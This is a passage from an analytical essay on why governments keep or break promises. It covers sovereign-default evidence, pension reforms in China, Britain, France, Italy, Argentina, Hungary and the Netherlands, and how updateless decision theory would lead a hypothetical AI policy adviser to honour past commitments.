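Lenders can punish a government for breaking its word more easily than most others it makes promises to, because they follow its record professionally and can raise the interest rate on its next loan. *Sustainable Plans and Mutual Default* (Chari and Kehoe, 1990) shows that fear of lost trust can be enough to prevent default altogether if the government is patient and its spending fluctuates enough, presumably because it then needs to borrow again.

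For about thirty years, researchers found little sign that lenders punished countries for defaulting. These countries could often borrow again within two years and didn't pay much more to do so. In *Sovereign Defaults* (2011), Cruces and Trebesch suspected that these studies had missed the effect because they recorded only whether a country had defaulted. They calculated how much lenders lost in 180 debt restructurings in 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. The average loss, or "haircut", was 37 per cent, but half of the haircuts were either below 23 per cent or above 53 per cent.

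Countries that imposed a haircut 22 percentage points larger had borrowing costs 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and still 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth years. They were also about 50 per cent less likely to regain access to international markets in any given year.

These are correlations. A country in deeper trouble may both impose a larger haircut and remain a riskier borrower, in which case lenders are charging for the risk rather than the broken promise. Cruces and Trebesch compare each country with itself over time, which controls for permanent differences between countries but not for how severe each crisis was.

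Even if the whole effect is punishment, it may be too small to deter a default. A government that owes 100 saves 22 by increasing its haircut by 22 points. If it then borrowed another 100 and paid the extra 1.5 points for five years, it would pay 7.5 more in interest. To oppose the default, a present-welfare adviser would need to point to other losses, such as years without access to credit or damage to domestic banks. Workers who lose part of a pension can't respond by charging the government more interest. The next section looks at how much trust governments lost by cutting pensions.

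### Many small breaches

If people react mildly to small breaches, an adviser that judges each case separately can destroy trust without recommending anything that looks harmful. Suppose ten ministries each ask it, in the same budget round, whether to scale back one old promise. Each cut gains 5 units of welfare. People barely react to a single cut but object to a pattern, so the loss from reduced trust, in the same units, is the square of the number of cuts. Each cut looks worthwhile on its own, with a gain of 5 and a loss of 1, but all ten together gain 50 and lose 100.

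| Promises trimmed | Welfare gained | Cost in lost trust | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

The adviser considers each trim assuming the other nine promises will stand. It finds a gain of 5 units and a loss of 1 from each, so it approves all ten and leaves the country 50 units worse off.

The argument fails if the adviser keeps a running total. If the ministries had asked one after another, the adviser would have seen that each trim would lose more trust than the last (1, then 3, then 5, then 7), and it would have stopped after two or three. The danger arises when the adviser can't see the total. The ministries might use separate copies of the adviser that share no records, or the adviser might measure trust with a survey too imprecise to detect the effect of one trim and so count the loss as zero every time.

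### What an AI adviser changes

The reputation models were written with human policymakers in mind, so applying them to AI advisers requires inference. Barthélemy and Mengus suggest that a government may keep its word partly because it takes effort to work out the best way of breaking it. An AI adviser could remove most of that effort. A ministry that once needed months of analysis to find out which promises it would gain from scaling back might check all of them every year. It would still have to change the law and face the courts, but it would have far more small breaches to consider. The same system could also add up the effects of these breaches across ministries, if the government set it up to do so.

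A running total may not help if one model advises many governments. Suppose ten governments each make one of the ten trims, and people who hear of a breach by one government trust the other nine less because they know all ten use the same model. Each government bears only a tenth of the damage from lost trust. Even the government that makes the tenth trim, which adds 19 units to the total damage, bears only 1.9 of them and gains 5. All ten governments go ahead even though they know about the other trims, and together they still end up 50 units worse off.

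If nurses can foresee a pension cut by asking the same model, they rely less on the promise from the start, and the government has less trust to lose by breaking it. In other cases, faster predictions could protect promises. Barro and Gordon define a period as the time during which a government enjoys the benefits of cheating. If people adjusted within days, the government would gain much less from a surprise.

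Rogoff (1986) notes that it matters whether people are dealing with a policymaker who strongly dislikes inflation or with a "robot" programmed never to inflate. In 1986 nobody could inspect a policymaker to find out which one they faced. If a government published its AI adviser's value specification, people could test how the adviser treats old promises, much as a fixed exchange rate lets them check on a central bank. They would still have to trust the minister to follow the advice.

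An AI system could also help by comparing every budget with every earlier promise and publishing the differences. This would make breaches easier to see and false alarms rarer, which by Stokey's reasoning should make trust easier to maintain. But a present-welfare adviser could use the same records to find the promises people have stopped checking, since breaking those would lose it the least trust.

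## What happened when governments changed pension promises

Pensions are the best place to study the harm from broken commitments, because people rely on them for decades. A firm that misjudges inflation can change its prices within months, but a worker whose pension is cut when she is 60 can't go back and save more in her thirties. Governments also tend to apply pension changes by date of birth, so researchers can compare people born a few months apart who are otherwise much alike.

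Researchers mostly measure backlash, in the form of protests, lost votes and falling trust. But the harm from a broken promise is what people lose because they relied on it, plus what everyone loses later if people stop relying on such promises. A government that quietly trims the yearly inflation adjustment to pensions can do a lot of harm with little backlash. A government can also provoke a backlash without breaking any promise, as Italy's did in 2019. An AI adviser that used public anger to estimate the harm from a breach would underestimate it in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

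Most of the evidence is about the age at which people can draw a state pension, which is a looser commitment than the offer to the nurses. People use the pension age to decide how much to save and when to retire, but few took a job in return for it.

### What doubt costs

A promise can lose much of its value before anyone breaks it. In *The Welfare Cost of Perceived Policy Uncertainty*, Luttmer and Samwick (2015) measured how much Americans' doubts about Social Security, the US state pension, reduced its value to them. In June 2011 they surveyed 3,053 people aged 25 to 59, asking what share they would receive of the benefits they were "supposed to get under current law", a wording meant to exclude uncertainty about future wages. Respondents placed balls into bins on a screen to show how likely they thought each level of benefit was. They then chose repeatedly between their uncertain benefits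 and a guaranteed percentage, until the researchers had narrowed down the guarantee that each person valued as much as the uncertain benefits.

On average, people expected to receive 59.4 per cent of what the law promised, and would have accepted a guaranteed 53.7 per cent instead. The difference, which the researchers give as 5.8 per cent after rounding, is what people would give up to avoid the political risk.

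A nurse with the same doubts in 1996 would have valued a promised pension of 20,000 the same as a guaranteed 10,740. Because of those doubts, even a government that kept its word and paid the full 20,000 would have spent nearly twice what the promise was worth to her when she decided whether to join.

Some of this pessimism was reasonable. In 2015 the programme's trustees projected that its reserves would run out in 2035, when income alone would cover about 78 per cent of benefits. That is still well above what respondents expected. People may also have been unusually worried because the survey took place while Congress and the president were negotiating over the federal debt limit and discussing Social Security reform.

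The guaranteed contract was hypothetical, and some respondents may have struggled to value it. Luttmer and Samwick tested for this by starting the series of choices at a random percentage, which should not affect the answers of people with settled views. It had a moderate effect. Correcting for it lowered the share of promised benefits that respondents would give up for certainty to 5.1 per cent, and a further correction for careless answers raised it to 6.7 per cent. The exact figure is uncertain, but the finding that respondents would give up several per cent seems fairly secure.

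Older respondents expected to receive more of their benefits and were less uncertain about them, yet they would have paid more for a guarantee. The researchers attribute this to older people having fewer ways to make up for a cut. In the mathematical model in *The Cost of Uncertainty about the Timing of Social Security Reform* (Caliendo, Gorry and Slavov, 2015), not knowing when or how reform will come is as bad as losing a few hundredths of one per cent of lifetime consumption for people who save optimally, but can be as bad as losing more than 1 per cent for people who don't save at all. Uncertainty therefore does the most harm to people with little besides the state pension.

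European workers have also been uncertain about their pensions. *Policy Uncertainty and Information Flows* (Ciani, Delavande and colleagues, 2022) uses interviews with 20,366 workers aged 50 to 64 in ten countries between 2004 and 2013. The median worker saw about a 50 per cent chance that the government would raise the retirement age before they retired, and a similar chance that it would cut benefits. In the year before a reform, these estimates rose by about 10 percentage points, whether or not the government had announced the reform.

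Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of what the government will do, and these workers did. They picked up signs of a reform from the news and online searches. But official announcements raised their estimates by only about 11 points. People's opinions didn't converge afterwards, and they moved further apart when the reform concerned the retirement age. So a government can't assume that people know about a change just because it has announced it.

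These two studies measure existing doubt, but neither estimates how much more doubt a cut to the nurses' pension would cause among teachers and soldiers. A present-welfare adviser would also need that estimate to advise on the cut.

### Less confidence, same contributions

On 10 September 2024 the standing committee of China's national legislature announced that it was considering raising retirement ages, and three days later it approved the increase. *Delaying Retirement via Procedural Shortcut* (2025) notes that the committee had given none of its usual signals that a bill was coming. The increase itself is slow, with the retirement age for men rising from 60 to 63 over fifteen years from January 2025.

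He Jingwei of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and his team later tested reactions in an online experiment with about 8,000 people. Three groups saw infographics proposing different delays to retirement, in the style of local government social media, and a control group did not. Caixin's *China's Retirement Age Overhaul Triggers Confidence Crisis Among Workers, Study Shows* (2026) reports that confidence in the pension fund fell but that most people still preferred to keep contributing the same amount. An AI-generated summary published with the article puts confidence after the fall at about 6.67 out of 10 but gives no figure for the control group, so the size of the fall is unclear. Civil servants and other state-sponsored employees lost the most confidence.

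The contribution results are weak evidence that the loss of confidence did little harm. Most Chinese employees have to contribute whether they trust the fund or not, and the participants were responding to a hypothetical policy. Someone who loses faith in a state pension might instead save more privately, or look for informal work that pays more in cash.

An earlier episode shows that Chinese households do respond to pension news. In November 2013 the Communist Party approved later retirement in principle, without saying how or when it would happen. Liu, Ling and Zou (2019), in *延迟退休政策宣告与城镇家庭储蓄率变动* (roughly, "The announcement of delayed retirement and changes in urban households' saving rates"), found that urban households' saving rate then fell by about 5 per cent for each member who had not yet retired. The main reason seems to be that people expected more years of wages, since saving should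 have risen if distrust of the pension system had mattered more. Households adjusted their plans more than a decade before the policy took effect, so any later change to it would have upset those plans.

### Late letters in Britain

British women could draw a state pension at 60 from the 1940s. The Pensions Act 1995 raised this age to 65, in steps over ten years from April 2010, and a 2011 act sped up the change and raised the age to 66. A woman born in early 1955 who had grown up expecting a pension in 2015 had to wait until 2021.

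The women nominally had fifteen years' notice before the first increase, but the Department for Work and Pensions didn't begin writing to them individually until April 2009. The parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, found that it should have started 28 months earlier, in December 2006. According to the UK Government's *Government's new decision* (2026), the ombudsman examined only how the department communicated the change, not losses caused by the change in the law. She found that the delay had deprived the women who complained of chances to make informed decisions but had not caused them direct financial loss, and proposed compensation of £1,000 to £2,950 each.

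The government refused in December 2024. It withdrew that decision because officials had not shown ministers a relevant report from 2007, then refused again on 29 January 2026. It accepts that the letters were late and has apologised, but argues that earlier letters would have made no difference to most of the women. The report evaluated 16 million pension forecasts that the department had posted to people of working age. Only 30 per cent of recipients in their forties had read any of the forecast, compared with 59 per cent of women in their fifties. People who already knew a lot about pensions were almost three times as likely to read it as people who knew little or nothing.

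The government's argument is about reliance. It holds that a woman lost nothing from the delay if a letter could not have changed what she knew or could do. The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) replies in *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026) that many women knew pension ages were rising but didn't realise that their own had risen. WASPI also argues that being left uninformed about your own future is an injury even if you could have done nothing about it.

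Outside evidence gives some support to the campaigners' view that information is valuable. Employment in Britain falls at the state pension age by more than financial incentives can explain. *Costly attention and retirement* (2026) attributes about half of this excess to mistaken beliefs about pensions, and finds that information letters improve welfare and raise employment. These results come from a model of how people decide what to pay attention to, so they don't show what a particular letter in 2006 would have achieved. They are compatible with the government's figures, since a letter that most people ignore can still help those who read it.

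WASPI has asked the High Court to review the government's second refusal to pay compensation, and in August 2026 it was waiting for a judge's permission to proceed. The court can only make the government reconsider, so a win would not lead directly to compensation. The minister Torsten Bell put the likely legal costs at about £120,000 plus VAT in a written answer of 20 October, published in UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026).

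The Institute for Government points out that Andy Burnham, now prime minister, had signed the campaign's pledge. In June he called for "recompense" for the women. A day later, according to Professional Pensions' *Andy Burnham clarifies stance on Waspi compensation* (2026), he accepted that the government had made its final decision.

Evidence on the political effects of the late letters is mixed. Pupaza (2021), in *The political consequences of demographic change*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, found that voters became lastingly disillusioned with politics when they learned of a policy long after it was decided. Her results on voting differ between versions of the work. One version, *Transparency and electoral consequences*, compares affected and unaffected people over time in two national surveys, and finds that the letters had no effect on which party people preferred.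 The other, *Transparency, Policy Review and Electoral Preferences*, compares people interviewed just before the letters went out with people interviewed just after receiving them, and finds that the governing party lost support and the Liberal Democrats gained it.

The finding on disillusionment therefore looks firmer than the one on parties. The Liberal Democrats' gain is also hard to interpret as voters punishing the government, because the party was in the governing coalition for much of the time the letters were going out.

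### France's reversal

Emmanuel Macron campaigned for the French presidency in 2017 on keeping the minimum pension age at 62. In 2022 he campaigned on raising it to 65 and won again, and in 2023 his government passed a law raising it to 64 in steps of three months per birth year. After weeks of strikes and mass demonstrations, the government had used a constitutional procedure to pass the law without a final vote in the National Assembly. Macron signed the law in April and it took effect in September, so the first people affected had less than five months to adjust.

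In late 2025 a weaker government needed the Socialists' help to survive, and parliament used the 2026 social security budget to suspend the increase in the minimum retirement age. The age stays at 62 years and nine months until January 2028. Unless parliament legislates again, it will then start rising again, to 64, roughly a year behind the original timetable. The suspension is in force in late 2026, and a presidential election is due in spring 2027.

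The backlash was large enough to change policy, but its cause is hard to identify. People lost up to two years of pension. Many thought the burden fell unfairly on those who had started work young, and many objected to how the government had avoided a vote. The 2017 promise may also have mattered, though Macron had openly replaced it by 2022.

The suspension lets people retire slightly earlier, so few of them will complain. But a 55-year-old French worker has seen the government legislate a rise in the retirement age from 62 to 64, then suspend it before an election that may change the age again. Luttmer and Samwick's results suggest that people close to retirement would pay the most to remove that kind of uncertainty.

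### Taking over private accounts in Argentina and Hungary

Argentina and Hungary went further by taking money already in people's accounts. Argentina introduced private pension accounts in 1994. In late 2008, during the financial crisis, the government closed the private funds, transferred roughly 25 to 30 billion dollars to the state system, and promised the account holders state pensions in return.

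Hungary required new workers to join private pension funds from 1998. In late 2010 the government told about three million members that those who stayed in the funds would stop earning rights to a state pension. Members could formally choose to stay, but few could afford to. About 97 per cent moved back to the state system, taking with them assets worth around a tenth of annual national output.

In both countries, savers had to exchange an account in their own name for a promise from the government that had just taken it. The promise could have been worth as much as the account or more, particularly in Argentina, where the crisis had reduced the funds' value. But savers had to trust the government to keep its promise, and the takeover gave them a reason to doubt that it would.

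A later fall in private saving or trust would be hard to attribute to the takeovers. Both came during or just after a financial crisis, when households had less money to save and had seen private investments lose value. Workers who had never held an account are an imperfect comparison group, especially in Hungary, where older workers could stay out of the private funds. These are the clearest breaches discussed here, but they are weak evidence of how much harm a breach causes.

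### A benefit that lowered trust

Italy's Quota 100 scheme of 2019 produced a backlash even though it broke no promise. For three years, it let people retire at 62 instead of the standard 67 if they had paid contributions for at least 38 years. About 380,000 people used it. Workers too young to reach 62 before the scheme closed could not qualify, however long they had contributed, but their own pensions and retirement age did not change.

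*The Unintended Costs of Early Retirement Policies* (Fiorentino and Mandile, 2026) compared these workers with slightly older ones, before and after the scheme began. The excluded workers' mental health deteriorated as soon as the scheme was introduced, and the effect lasted at least two years. It was concentrated among people who had paid enough contributions and were excluded only by their age. *Italy's early retirement reform harmed both workers and the party* (2026), a summary by SHARE-ERIC, which runs the survey used in the study, reports no such decline among people who also lacked the contributions. The study covered only men and found the strongest effects among manual workers.

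In a separate survey, people born just too late to qualify for Quota 100 reported less trust in parliament, parties and politicians than people born just early enough. Trust in the legal system, which had no part in the scheme, was the same in both groups. The League, the party that had championed the scheme, lost more votes in towns with many excluded workers than it gained in towns with many beneficiaries.

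The mental health comparison is strong evidence that perceived unfairness can hurt people on its own, because only people with enough contributions reacted. The trust result is less decisive because people on the other side of the cut-off had just received a valuable benefit. Part of the gap in trust could come from their gratitude rather than from resentment among those who missed out.

An adviser that used trust surveys to detect broken commitments would have wrongly found one in Italy. It could also miss a real one. Trimming the nurses' pensions would reduce them all in the same proportion, so it might cause less resentment than Quota 100 while doing the nurses far more harm.

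### How Dutch opinion changed

In 2012, after years of debate, the Dutch government decided to raise the state pension age from 65 towards 67. Parlevliet (2017), in *What drives public acceptance of reforms?*, used a panel survey of about 2,000 households that had asked almost every year since 2004 which measure people preferred to keep the state pension affordable: a lower pension at 65, higher contributions from workers, or a pension age of 67. The share who ranked the higher age first or second rose from just over 40 per cent in 2004 to more than 70 per cent in 2012.

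Age, income and family circumstances explained little of this. The calendar year mattered most, which Parlevliet interprets as the Dutch gradually learning that something had to change. Official committees had recommended a higher pension age in 1987 and 1993, and more reports followed in 2006 and 2008. The finance minister had already mentioned the idea when the government was designing the pension in the 1950s. The original promise therefore came with something close to a written exception, though few workers are likely to have known about it.

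The panel measured something weaker than acceptance, because respondents could not choose to leave the pension as it was. Most of the growth in support for a higher pension age came from a fall in support for higher contributions, while support for lower pensions stayed at about 20 per cent throughout. When the pension age began to rise in 2013, support for raising it further fell but stayed above its 2004 level. By then the surveyors had also reworded the question and recruited younger households, so the fall may not be entirely due to people changing their minds.

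In the panel, people who scored higher on conscientiousness, a trait that includes keeping one's obligations, were less likely to make the higher age their first choice, by about one percentage point for a typical difference in scores. This is weak evidence that promises matter in themselves, because conscientious people may simply dislike change.

### Whether voters punish reformers

Fornero and Lo Prete (2017), in *Voting in the aftermath of a pension reform*, studied elections in 21 advanced countries between 1990 and 2010 and found no robust link between passing a major pension reform and losing office. Reforms did less harm to a government's chances of re-election in countries where people understood more about economics and finance.

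Elsa Fornero, who co-wrote the study, was Italy's labour minister in 2011 and was responsible for the unpopular pension law known by her name. Quota 100 let people retire before the age that law had set. The study's measure of financial knowledge is rough because it relies on business leaders' ratings of their fellow citizens.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Fornero and Lo Prete report that Alesina and colleagues found no clear relation between large budget cuts and re-election, while Buti and colleagues found that reforms of job protection and retirement schemes slightly reduced a government's chances. The findings differ partly because the researchers counted reforms differently. Buti and colleagues dated a reform from when it took effect, which might be years after the vote. Fornero and Lo Prete dated it from the signing of the law and left out minor changes to pension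 formulas.

Governments also choose when to reform pensions. If they mostly do so when they expect to stay in power afterwards, the average reform will look politically safe, even if the reforms they avoided would have lost them an election. A reform that spares everyone close to retirement may lose few votes because it breaks few promises that people have relied on. So the fact that voters didn't punish governments doesn't show that breaking pension promises is harmless.

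Generosity doesn't secure voters' lasting loyalty either. In *The Short Life of a Campaign Promise*, Ganslmeier warns that parties may need to make ever larger offers to win over voters who have come to expect rewards. This fits the experience of the League, which lost votes after delivering Quota 100 as promised.

### Telling the causes of anger apart

People who object to a pension change may be angry because the government broke a promise, left them poorer, treated them worse than others, or didn't tell them in time. Most reforms involve several of these at once, so only a comparison that changes one and holds the others constant can separate their effects.

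Quota 100 comes closest to isolating the effect of unfair treatment. The British letters told women about a law already in force, so the women's responses show how people react to learning of a change. But each woman learned of her loss and of the department's lateness at the same time. To isolate the effect of poor notice, researchers would have to compare women who learned of the same loss at different times.

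When Ireland raised its pension age, workers' dates of birth determined whether they were affected. *The unintended consequences of a pension age increase* (2026) found that affected workers were no more likely than the others to be in work, but were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to receive a disability payment. This is good evidence of the change's effects on them, but it can't separate the effect of the lost income from that of the broken expectation, because each affected worker suffered both.

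| Comparison | What differs between the groups | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Italian workers either side of the Quota 100 cut-off | Access to a new benefit | Unfair treatment, with no promise broken |
| British women before and after their letters | Knowledge of a change already in law | Learning of the change, but not lateness alone |
| Irish workers either side of a birth date | Pension age | Loss and changed rule together |
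| Chinese survey groups | Length of the proposed delay | Size of the loss |
| Dutch households over ten years | The year, and whatever changed with it | No single cause |
| Governments in 21 countries | Whether they passed a major reform | No single cause |

None of these comparisons isolates the broken promise, the cause that matters most for an AI adviser. To isolate it, a study would have to compare people who received the same pension after being told different things. Suppose three groups of nurses all retire on 18,000. The government promised the first group 20,000, forecast 20,000 for the second without promising it, and told the third to expect 18,000 from the start. If the second group were angrier than the third, the difference would come from disappointment, and if the first were angrier than the second, that difference would come from the broken promise.

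Researchers could describe these situations to randomly chosen people in a survey experiment and measure their anger. But the harm from a broken commitment also depends on what real nurses gave up over thirty years, which a questionnaire can't reproduce.

### Phasing in changes and protecting accrued rights

Governments can change a pension promise with much less harm if they give people time to prepare. A worker who learns at 40 that her pension will start two years later can save a little more each year, while one who learns at 59 can do very little. When the Dutch government ended its subsidies for early retirement in the mid-2000s, it agreed to lenient transition periods for older workers after mass union protests. Workers aged 55 to 65 were later no more opposed to a higher pension age than those aged 35 to 45. Parlevliet suggests that transition periods may be one reason, though many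 in the older group had already retired early.

Sudden changes can also save less than they appear to. Serrano Alarcon and colleagues (2022) studied Italy's abrupt rise in women's retirement age in *Health and labour market effects of an abrupt and unanticipated rise*. They warn that people in poor health may have to stay in harmful jobs, and that higher sickness and disability costs could offset part of the saving. The rise in Irish disability payments suggests this danger is real.

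Advance notice of a pension change helps only people who know about it. *Pension knowledge and the effectiveness of pension reforms*, a 2021 study of seven European countries, found that many people don't know the pension rules that apply to them. People with less education and weaker numeracy didn't update their knowledge after a reform, and only the well informed changed how long they worked. Even if an act of parliament gives fifteen years of notice, it may therefore do almost nothing to help a cleaner prepare, because a cleaner is less likely than a civil servant to know about the change.

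A phased change also has to avoid sharp cutoffs. If everyone born before 1 January keeps the old pension age and everyone born later waits two more years, people born days apart are treated very differently, which causes the same grievance as Quota 100. Steps of three months for each year of birth, as in France, keep the gap between adjacent birth years small. But small steps are also harder to notice, so a government may choose them to avoid a backlash rather than to avoid harm.

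A stronger safeguard is to protect accrued rights, the part of a pension that people have already earned through work or contributions. Suppose that in 2011, halfway through the nurses' thirty years, the government had cut the full pension from 20,000 to 18,000. With accrued rights protected, each nurse would keep half of the old pension (10,000) and earn half of the new one (9,000), for a total of 19,000.

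In 2011 the nurses still had fifteen years of work ahead of them, so an adviser that re-optimises for present welfare would count the wards left short-staffed if some of them quit over a pension cut. A rule that protects accrued rights allows cuts only to pensions for future work, where the adviser's calculation includes how workers would respond. It would rule out the 2026 trim, because by then the nurses have earned the whole pension.

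The protection is incomplete. Under the 1996 offer, a nurse received the pension only if she stayed for thirty years, so on a strict legal reading she might have accrued nothing after fifteen. Even with half the pension secure, she would have given up more than half of her alternatives. A 47-year-old nurse who heard the news in 2011 could leave for a private hospital, but she would start fifteen years behind a colleague who had taken the better-paid job at 32.

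## How updateless decision theory treats a promise already made

A law that protects accrued rights would prevent the ministry from cutting the nurses' pension. Without such a law, the ministry could cut it, and a present-welfare adviser would recommend doing so. Some philosophers and AI researchers think such an adviser goes wrong in how it chooses, whatever it values. They think a system that measured each year's welfare the same way as this adviser could still have good reason to pay the nurses in full.

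### Parfit's hitchhiker

The usual example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a man is dying in the desert when a driver offers him a lift to the city, on condition that he pays her $1,000 from a cash machine there. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether he is lying. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

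Suppose he reaches the city. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent takes the action with the best effects. Paying now can't bring about a rescue that is already over, so he keeps the money. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent takes the action he would most like to learn he had taken. He already knows he is safe, so learning that he had paid would mean only that he was $1,000 poorer, and he again keeps the money. But a man who knows he will reason in either way can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave him behind.

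Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the hitchhiker should follow the policy that is best overall, judged from before he had his present information. If his policy is to pay, the driver believes him 99 times in 100 and wrongly drives off once in 100. Averaged over all cases, this costs him $990 in fares and $10,000 from being left behind. If his policy is to refuse, she realizes he won't pay and drives off 99 times in 100.

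| Theory | What the man compares in the city | Choice | Expected result, seen from the desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The effects of paying and refusing | Refuses | −$990,000 |
| EDT | What each choice would tell him, given that he is safe | Refuses | −$990,000 |
| UDT | Whole policies, judged from the desert | Pays | −$10,990 |

The government that hired the nurses is in the hitchhiker's position because it needed help first and has to pay later. A present-welfare adviser in 2026 reasons like the causal theorist who has reached the city.

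### Choosing a policy before looking

Dai (2009) set out the idea behind UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagines an AI that receives a string of data and has to return an answer. For each answer it could give, the AI works out what would happen in every possible world, including those that conflict with the data, which an ordinary agent would first discard. It therefore counts worlds in which it never receives the data but somebody has predicted how it would respond to it.

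The 2009 version chose one answer at a time. Dai explains in a comment on *UDT1.01* that he had assumed this would amount to choosing the best strategy overall. It doesn't always, and in February 2010 he published a version that chooses the whole strategy directly. *Updateless Decision Theory*, by the LessWrong contributors abramdemski and JoshuaFox, gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently after the other result. An agent that picks one answer at a time may take the $10 because it expects that it would have done the same after the other result. An agent that picks a strategy for both results always takes the $20.

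McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the later version as a formula. For every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent uses f, and U(E) is how good it is. These probabilities form the agent's prior, meaning what it believed before it received any input. The agent finds the mapping with the highest total, and only then looks at its input and does what the mapping prescribes.

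Choosing a whole strategy would help an adviser that runs in many copies. In the earlier example of ten ministries, each copy approved its own trim, and together they left the country 50 units worse off. If the copies chose a joint strategy that set each copy's decision by its ministry's name, they would approve two or three trims and reject the others, for a net gain of 6 units, even if they couldn't communicate.

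An updateless agent can still act on what it learns, because its mapping can prescribe different actions for different observations. The best policy in 1996 might have been to pay the nurses 20,000 from age 62, or from 64 if lifespans rose a lot. A UDT adviser would then check how long nurses live before making its recommendation. It wouldn't adopt a policy that withheld the 20,000 once the nurses had done the work, because nurses who foresaw that exception would have gone elsewhere.

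### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker gets his life in return for his $1,000, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing back. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what you would do, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega, whom you will never meet again, asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay on tails.

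Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. A UDT agent pays. Agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse, though both would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough. For EDT this means any time before the agent sees the coin. For CDT it has to be before Omega examines the agent, because a later decision can't affect what Omega found. Nesov rules out any such agreement by having Omega appear only after the toss.

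Some public promises have this structure. Suppose the government of 1996 had also promised 1,000 a year in retirement to nurses who kept themselves available for an epidemic, and no epidemic came. The promise would have been valuable if one had come. A UDT adviser in 2026 would still recommend paying, provided an epidemic had been likely enough in 1996.

### Older accounts of carrying out a plan

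Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to carry out a plan that no longer looks worthwhile. In Kavka (1983), *The Toxin Puzzle*, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight. The money arrives in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind.

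In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you win a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. Most people would gladly accept the illness for the money, but by tomorrow afternoon they will have no reason to drink, because the prize depends only on tonight's intention. Kavka argues that you can't form an intention just because having it would benefit you, since an intention has to rest on reasons for the act itself. A present-welfare adviser in 1996 has the same problem, because it would gain from sincerely intending to pay the nurses in full but knows that it will see no reason to pay them in 2026.

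Edward McClennen and David Gauthier think it is rational to drink the toxin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), they hold that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns, even when it leads to an act that does not serve them best. McClennen calls this resolute choice. *Dynamic Choice* notes that many philosophers find drinking the toxin absurd and count it against the theory.

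A resolute chooser acts on a plan she actually made. In the toxin puzzle, she drinks because she decided the night before that she would, and had good reason to decide it. In counterfactual mugging, an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) pays Omega without having planned anything. For a government, resolute choice would cover the promises it made, while UDT would also cover promises it never made but would have been wise to make.

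Michael Bratman's account is more cautious. He thinks there is some rational pressure to stick to a plan, especially when one would later regret giving it up. This gives someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement a good reason to stick to a savings plan. It probably gives the ministry less reason to keep its promise to the nurses, because if it trimmed their pension and lost no trust, it would have little to regret.

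Gauthier's best-known proposal is constrained maximisation. Stephen Darwall describes it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement not to cheat, because others would often refuse to make one with somebody who didn't keep it. Parfit (2001) objects that people would do better still by seeming trustworthy and cheating whenever it benefited them. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" to manage this, since others can often see their real intentions. How far this applies to an AI adviser depends mostly on whether outsiders can test the adviser.

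According to the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory supported carrying out both promises and threats, while his 1994 theory supported only promises. The test in Gauthier (1994), *Assure and Threaten*, is roughly whether carrying on with the plan still leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Someone whose threat has failed is already worse off for having made it, and carrying it out would make things worse.

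The nurses' pension passes this test if their work was worth more than the pension costs. The epidemic payment fails because, as things turned out, the government would have done better not to offer it. UDT supports keeping both promises, since it judges each policy across all the histories that seemed possible beforehand.

### What follows for public promises

UDT supports paying the nurses in full if the policy of paying was worth having in 1996, counting everything that nurses would have done differently under another policy. This condition includes the effect of later policy on earlier decisions, which is the term that dropped out of Kydland and Prescott's equation, but it gives no weight to the promise itself.

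Yudkowsky and Soares describe a puzzle with the same structure as the hitchhiker's. An agent faces two transparent boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. A reliable predictor filled the second box only because it foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. Under UDT and its close relative functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, the agent should leave the $1,000. Many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because refusing to pay would betray someone who saved the hitchhiker's life. If so, the intuition that he should pay is partly moral and supports UDT less than it seems to.

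UDT also differs from ordinary promise-keeping in how it treats the nurses who would have stayed for thirty years whatever pension they expected. If the ministry could reliably identify them, a UDT adviser would see no reason to pay them the full 20,000, because the policy of paying them never changed what they did. Someone who thinks promises matter in themselves would pay them the same as the other nurses.

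UDT can also require a government to do things that nobody promised. On the flood plain in the earlier example, families stay away if they foresee that the government won't build levees. Suppose they settle anyway with probability q, at a net loss of 20 million. Never building levees is then worth −20q million, which beats the −5 million of a plain settled with levees as long as q is below a quarter. If the families do settle, a UDT adviser that had put q at a tenth would tell the government to let the floods do 30 million of damage when 15 million would prevent it, even if no minister had ever announced such a policy.

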